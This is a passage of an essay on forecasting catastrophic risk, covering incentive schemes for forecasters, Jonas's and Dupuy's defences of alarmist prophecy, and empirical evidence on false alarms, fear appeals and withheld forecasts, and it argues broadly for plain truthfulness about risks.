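Nobody can collect a bet after human extinction, but the pessimist can be paid in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Ignoring the delay before repayment, Yudkowsky gains on average if the chance that AI ends the world by then is above 50%. But the bet is also a 13-year loan at about 5.5% interest a year above inflation, and people accept such loans for ordinary reasons. A 10% chance that the world will end during those years would raise the interest rate a borrower should accept by only 0.8 percentage points a year. Bets like this can therefore show that someone is very worried, but they barely distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% risk.

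Giving forecasters a share in the result still partly works when the risk is extinction. An expert who will receive $1 million in 2100 if humanity is still alive has a reason to recommend whatever makes survival most likely, and the promise requires no payment after an extinction. But the money adds little to the expert's existing reasons to want humanity to survive, and it doesn't reward an accurate probability. Choosing actions at random would mean sometimes leaving the danger alone on purpose, and charging forecasters only for error would require several extinctions.

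The remaining possibility is to score forecasters on something else. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) requires that the forecaster's report not affect this substitute. Payers can meet this condition by making sure the substitute's outcome is settled before anyone reads the report. For example, they could score forecasts of next month's laboratory accidents and keep the forecasts sealed until the month is over. Skill at predicting accidents may not carry over to predicting extinction, though, because forecasters get regular feedback on accidents but none on extinction.

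Another substitute is the judgement of other forecasters. Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed this method, called reciprocal scoring, in 2021, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a version of it. Organisers divide forecasters into separate groups and pay each person for predicting another group's median answer. If people expect the other group to work hard and report honestly, their best guess at its answer is often close to their own estimate of the risk. Because scores don't depend on whether the catastrophe happens, organisers don't have to wait to find out, and forecasters can't improve their scores by making the world more predictable.

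Forecasters could still improve their scores by influencing one another. If the other group reads a forecaster's frightening report before answering, its median may rise towards that forecaster's figure, and the forecaster will earn money for being persuasive. The groups must therefore answer before seeing each other's work. Some market designs also settle bets from the traders' own reports when nobody can verify the outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) notes that a recent design of this kind makes honesty the best strategy, but only under assumptions that may fail in practice.

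Forecasters can also agree on a wrong answer. If everyone expects the others to say 1%, everyone can earn the full reward by saying 1%, whatever the actual risk is. A forecaster who has found evidence for a risk of 20%, but expects the other group's median to be 3%, does best by answering 3%. Organisers can also ask for the forecaster's own estimate, but they can't reward its accuracy. Reciprocal scoring therefore works best when the relevant evidence is widely known and gives the least reward to someone who has noticed a danger that everyone else has missed.

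## Is it justified to announce a catastrophe in order to prevent it?

Someone who cares more about preventing a disaster than about being rewarded for accuracy may predict it loudly, hoping to be wrong. The best-known defence of this practice is in the philosopher Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. Jonas wrote that people prophesy doom in order to avert it, so it would be deeply unjust to mock alarmists later because things turned out less badly. In his view, "to have been wrong may be their merit" (quoted in Dinneen, 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*).

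### Giving the bad forecast priority

Jonas thought technology had made humanity's power outgrow its foresight. Small decisions now add up to changes across the whole planet, and nobody can calculate their distant effects. Where so much is at stake, he gave priority to "the Bad over the Good Prognosis" (quoted in Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*). In his view, nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole.

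Jonas also thought that fear could teach people what they value, because they recognise what they don't want sooner than what they do. He called this the "heuristics of fear". The fear he meant differs from the instinctive fear of a violent death. Few people feel it for strangers who will be born in 200 years, so he asked them to cultivate it by imagining those lives in detail.

A government can follow Jonas's rule without misreporting a probability. If it learns that a technology has a 1% chance of destroying humanity, it can refuse the gamble. But Jonas also wrote that politicians might one day need Plato's "noble lie" to make people accept a more frugal life, though he hoped that "the grim truth can also inspire". Dinneen reads the passages on lying, and others on a possible benevolent tyranny, as warnings about what politics might come to if people did not restrain themselves first. That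 reading is charitable, but a philosopher who writes that leaders may have to lie also gives readers a reason to doubt later warnings of catastrophe.

Another difficulty with the rule is that the bad prognosis may be terrible whatever people do. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong forms of precaution forbid every option, including doing nothing. Jonas could answer that his rule covers only threats to humanity as a whole. But even then, nuclear weapons kept ready to deflect an asteroid would reduce one risk of extinction and might add to another, and a government can't decide whether to keep them without considering how likely each is. In *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme* (2006), Godard objects to assessments that look only at potential damage and give every unrefuted hypothesis the same weight. He prefers provisional and proportionate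 precautions.

### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who builds on Jonas, observes that people often know about a danger and still don't act. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he argues that this is because they cannot believe what they know, not because they are uncertain. The philosopher Henri Bergson recalled that before August 1914 he had thought war with Germany both probable and impossible, and was then astonished at how easily it became real. Dupuy also cites an English researcher's finding that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think it has a solution.

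Dupuy blames this disbelief on how we ordinarily think about time. In what he calls "occurring time", the future branches like a decision tree. Because some branches avoid the catastrophe, it doesn't seem real enough to fear. A warning in occurring time describes a branch that people can still avoid. Dupuy accepts that this is logical, and gives the example of Bison Futé, the French traffic service, which announces the jams that will form if drivers don't change their plans. He doubts only that such warnings can make a catastrophe believable.

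Dupuy therefore proposes thinking in "projected time", in which there is only one future and it is as fixed as the past. People imagine themselves living after the catastrophe and look back at the present from there. What they foresee affects what they do, and what they do brings about the future, in a loop. His model in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* is a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah, tired of being ignored, dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that many people have died. When they ask who died, he says that they did, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false".

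A public prediction can hold in projected time only if it is a fixed point, meaning that it still comes true after people react to it. French economic planners after the Second World War tried to find such a point by consulting widely to produce a picture of the future that people would want and would find believable enough to work towards.

A catastrophe can't be a fixed future that people believe in and then prevent, because if they prevent it, it was never the future. Dupuy admits this, and avoids the contradiction by adding the words "barring an accident". In his fixed future, people avoid the catastrophe, except for a very small probability, ε, that they fail. If ε were zero, people would have nothing to fear, so they would relax and prevention would stop working. He insists that the single future contains both the catastrophe and its avoidance until one of them happens, somewhat like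 superposed states in quantum mechanics, so ε is not an ordinary probability divided between two branches.

Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, uses the Cold War as an example. The superpowers came close to nuclear war dozens of times, and Robert McNamara concluded that they had simply been lucky. Dupuy suggests that the near misses may also have protected them by keeping them afraid of nuclear war.

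The same essay attacks the "collapsologists", French writers who announce the end of industrial civilisation. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, called collapse certain by about 2030 and thought people could alter its course only slightly. Dupuy believes that such announcements discourage people from acting and so make collapse more likely. He also rejects as absurd the maxim, which others have credited to him, that treating a catastrophe as certain gives the best chance of avoiding it. He asks people to treat the catastrophe as necessary, which he distinguishes from certain. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because a citizen who is told that the future is fixed will probably also take it to be certain.

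### Does the argument work?

Ordinary probability gives the same answer as Dupuy's loop. Suppose a catastrophe has a 30% risk if nobody acts and no risk if people act effectively, and each percentage point of forecast risk raises the chance of effective action by 10 points. A forecast of 7.5% then makes effective action 75% likely, which leaves a risk of 0.25 × 30%, or 7.5%. The forecast is self-consistent because it matches the risk that remains after people respond to it. If people were ten times as responsive, the self-consistent forecast would be about 1%. It could never be zero, because nobody would act on a forecast of zero and the risk would then be 30%.

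This is Dupuy's ε, and it needs only a branching future. His solution is therefore coherent, but not because of the new metaphysics. A forecast of 1% keeps the risk that low only if it makes people about 97% likely to act, which is in tension with Dupuy's initial observation that people ignore far larger dangers.

Shores (2022), in *Diabolical Diagramming*, reconstructs the theory from Dupuy's other writings and finds further problems. In this version, the fixed point is a date after the catastrophe, and the prophet states that the catastrophe will have happened by then. The statement counts as true when the prophet makes it and becomes false if the date arrives without a disaster. Shores asks what happens as such dates keep passing, since a record of the predictions beside actual events would look much like branching time. He also asks why people shouldn't focus on a good future instead,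 as the French planners did.

Shores's main objection is practical. Dupuy's proposal requires people to coordinate around a shared picture of the future, but those who profit from fossil fuels have reason to reject it, and some may expect to escape the consequences. Shores retells the writer Douglas Rushkoff's account of advising five wealthy men who wanted to know how to control their guards after society collapsed. Dupuy's diagnosis may also be wrong in many cases, because people who fully believe in a danger may still do nothing if most of the benefit of acting would go to others.

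Being honest about the method can also undermine it. Dupuy notes that the traditional prophet's method works better when listeners don't know they are part of it. In his democratic version they do know, because they agree together to treat the future as fixed. But people who remember agreeing to this will also remember that the catastrophe is avoidable, and that thought is what stopped them from taking it seriously before.

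According to Shores, Dupuy requires a theory of time to be consistent and useful, but it need not be true. The value of Dupuy's own theory then depends on whether it moves people to act. In *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, a favourable review of Dupuy's main book on the subject, Childs thinks the theory could break the paralysis over climate change, but cites no case in which it has.

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert makes a similar argument without the metaphysics. He observes that a warning of disaster "if no action is taken" may have little effect, since everyone knows that somebody will take action. An outright prediction of disaster may move people more, which might be why people make such predictions. This is plausible, but Schubert offers no data, and it doesn't justify presenting the risk without action as the overall risk. An honest outright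 forecast will alarm people only if the danger remains high after allowing for the expected response, as in Ord's estimate of one in six.

### The case for plain truthfulness

The best argument for exaggerating a risk comes from a single case. Suppose an official will fund a cheap and effective remedy only for risks above 10%, and an expert believes there is an 8% chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. If the expert announces 12%, they save 80,000 lives on average, and giving a false number seems a small wrong by comparison.

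However, the official has other dangers to consider. Suppose two dangers would each kill a million people, and the government can afford to halve the risk of only one. The first has a probability of 10% and the second 4%, so halving the first risk saves 50,000 lives on average and halving the second saves 20,000. If the experts on the second danger announce 16%, the government will expect to save 80,000 lives there and will choose it, saving 30,000 fewer lives on average than if it had chosen the first. The experts may never learn of this, because they study only their own danger.

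Listeners also discount warnings when they know that some experts exaggerate. Suppose that one danger in five is serious, with a risk of 40%, and the rest are mild, with a risk of 10%. Half of all experts report honestly, and the other half announce 40% whatever they find. Out of ten dangers, experts will then report a 40% risk for the two serious ones and four of the mild ones. The average risk in those six cases is only 20%, so a government that acts on risks above 25% should ignore all six reports, including the honest ones. In the earlier volcano example, a town could correct for a geologist's exaggeration because it knew how much the geologist wanted an evacuation, but the public seldom knows this about the people who warn it.

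Schneider, the climatologist who later called for probabilities on emissions scenarios, described the temptation in *Discover* magazine in 1989. He said that scientists who want public support have to offer frightening scenarios and mention few of their doubts, and that each must find a balance between being effective and being honest. He added that he hoped this meant being both. Admitting to the temptation lost him some trust, and for years critics used the remark, often without its last sentence, as evidence that climate scientists exaggerate.

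### False alarms

Tornado warnings provide the best evidence on whether people discount alarms that prove false. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are not followed by a tornado in the warned area. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for differences such as storm strength, they found that tornadoes killed more people where more of the recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

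Surveys have not consistently found the change in behaviour that would explain those deaths. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). The actual false-alarm rate in people's counties did not correlate with what they believed it to be, or predict whether they said they took shelter. An earlier survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) also found that people misjudged their county's rate, but those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Unlike surveys, the casualty figures that Simmons and Sutter used do not depend on memory or stated intentions. But false alarms were not randomly assigned, and places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may be more dangerous in other ways.

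In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to decide each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice. A computer gave them advice, and its rate of false alarms varied between groups. Volunteers made worse decisions when the rate was very high or very low, and reducing it slightly made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. This favours being candid about the risk, though the volunteers had nothing serious to lose.

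The cry-wolf effect is therefore probably real but smaller and less regular than the fable suggests. These false alarms were also honest, and people may react more strongly when they discover that someone exaggerated on purpose. On the other hand, residents of tornado country hear several warnings a year, while few people hear enough forecasts of global catastrophe from one source to learn how accurate it is. People are more likely to judge a new forecaster by someone else's failed prediction, such as Ehrlich's prediction of famines.

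### Frightening messages

Fear does influence people, on average, but the effect is modest. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined experiments on 27,372 people and found that frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. Messages that also told people how to protect themselves had about twice the effect of those that didn't (0.43 against 0.21). The paper found no conditions under which fear reliably backfired. However, most of the experiments concerned health, where people can protect themselves by having a test or giving up cigarettes, and individuals have no similar way to protect themselves from a nuclear war.

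The largest experiment on a shared danger is *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024), by Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group. One intervention presented the facts about climate change in deliberately gloomy terms. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious number-spotting task that funded tree planting.

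The gloomy message raised sharing by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. Other interventions worked best for beliefs and policy support, but raised them by only 2.3% and 2.6%. None of the 11, including the gloomy message, got people to work for more trees, and several reduced the number, perhaps partly because people had already spent time and patience on the intervention. Sharing may still matter politically, since governments respond to what voters talk about, but one short online session is not enough to tell whether it has any further effect.

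Frightened people may also do the wrong thing. On 31 May 2013, eleven days after a tornado had killed 24 people in and around Moore, Oklahoma, a television forecaster urged viewers in the path of another tornado to drive south if they could not get underground. Thousands of people started driving, and traffic came to a standstill. Everyone killed directly by the tornado was in a vehicle, although several were storm chasers. If the storm had crossed the jammed highways at full strength, many more people could have died.

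None of these experiments tests Schubert's suggestion directly. A direct test would require giving two groups the same facts with the same level of alarm, telling one that a disaster is coming and the other that it will come unless people act, and measuring what each group does. The finding that fear works better alongside a remedy gives some reason to expect the second message to do well, because people who hear it learn that their actions matter.

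### Withholding a true forecast

A rule against exaggeration doesn't require forecasters to publish every true forecast at once, because the public's reaction can itself be the disaster. On 13 September 2007 the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The report was true, and customers withdrew about £1 billion the next day. The run ended only after the government guaranteed their deposits. A year later the Bank of England secretly lent two larger banks, RBS and HBOS, as much as £61.6 billion. It revealed the loans in November 2009, after the banks had repaid them.

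Secrecy was easier to defend in 2008 than it usually is. The Bank of England could remove the danger itself, depositors could do nothing useful except withdraw their money, and the secret had to last only a year or so. One drawback was that shareholders of Lloyds, another British bank, voted to buy HBOS in November 2008 without knowing that HBOS had received emergency loans.

Those conditions seldom hold for other disasters, where people need the information to protect themselves. Officials also tend to overestimate how much people panic. Enrico Quarantelli and other sociologists who studied fires, floods and explosions found that people rarely panic and usually help one another. Dupuy complains that experts on energy and climate, fearing they would cause panic, informed only governments, which did nothing.

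People can also die because they were reassured. In March 2009, after months of small earthquakes around the Italian city of L'Aquila, a technician named Giampaolo Giuliani caused alarm by predicting a large one. Officials wanted to calm the public, and one told a television reporter that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. On 6 April an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives testified that some of the dead would normally have spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor, but had stayed inside because of the reassurances. A court convicted that official and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeal court later cleared the scientists and reduced the official's sentence. Officials could have truthfully told residents that a large earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, rather than trying to frighten or comfort them.

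Resignation is a more serious worry for dangers that take decades to avert. In a 2021 survey by Caroline Hickman and colleagues of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. The survey doesn't show that forecasts caused this belief, or that people who hold it do less to avert the danger. But if a gloomy forecast made people give up, it would come true, and the forecaster might never learn that it had been wrong before people acted on it.

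False hope can also fulfil itself. King and Mertens describe an experiment from the 1960s in which experimenters told teachers that certain pupils were about to make remarkable intellectual progress. They had chosen the pupils at random, yet eight months later those pupils' test scores had risen more than their classmates'. Later researchers have warned against overstating the effect. The experimenters planted only favourable expectations, to avoid harming any child, but they still had to deceive the teachers.

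Forecasters can often encourage people without deceiving them. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 20% if people keep working to prevent it and 90% if they give up. Forecasters who announce only the 90% figure could make it accurate by discouraging everyone, and those who announce only the 20% figure could make it accurate by keeping people at work. If they instead give both figures and explain what each depends on, they withhold nothing and show people why giving up would be a mistake.

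If nobody can prevent a disaster, silence about it might spare people some misery, but it would also stop them from deciding how to spend the time they have left. The forecaster may also be wrong that nothing can be done. If the physicist in Harel's asteroid example had kept quiet out of kindness, the engineer would have had no reason to invent a way to stop the asteroid.
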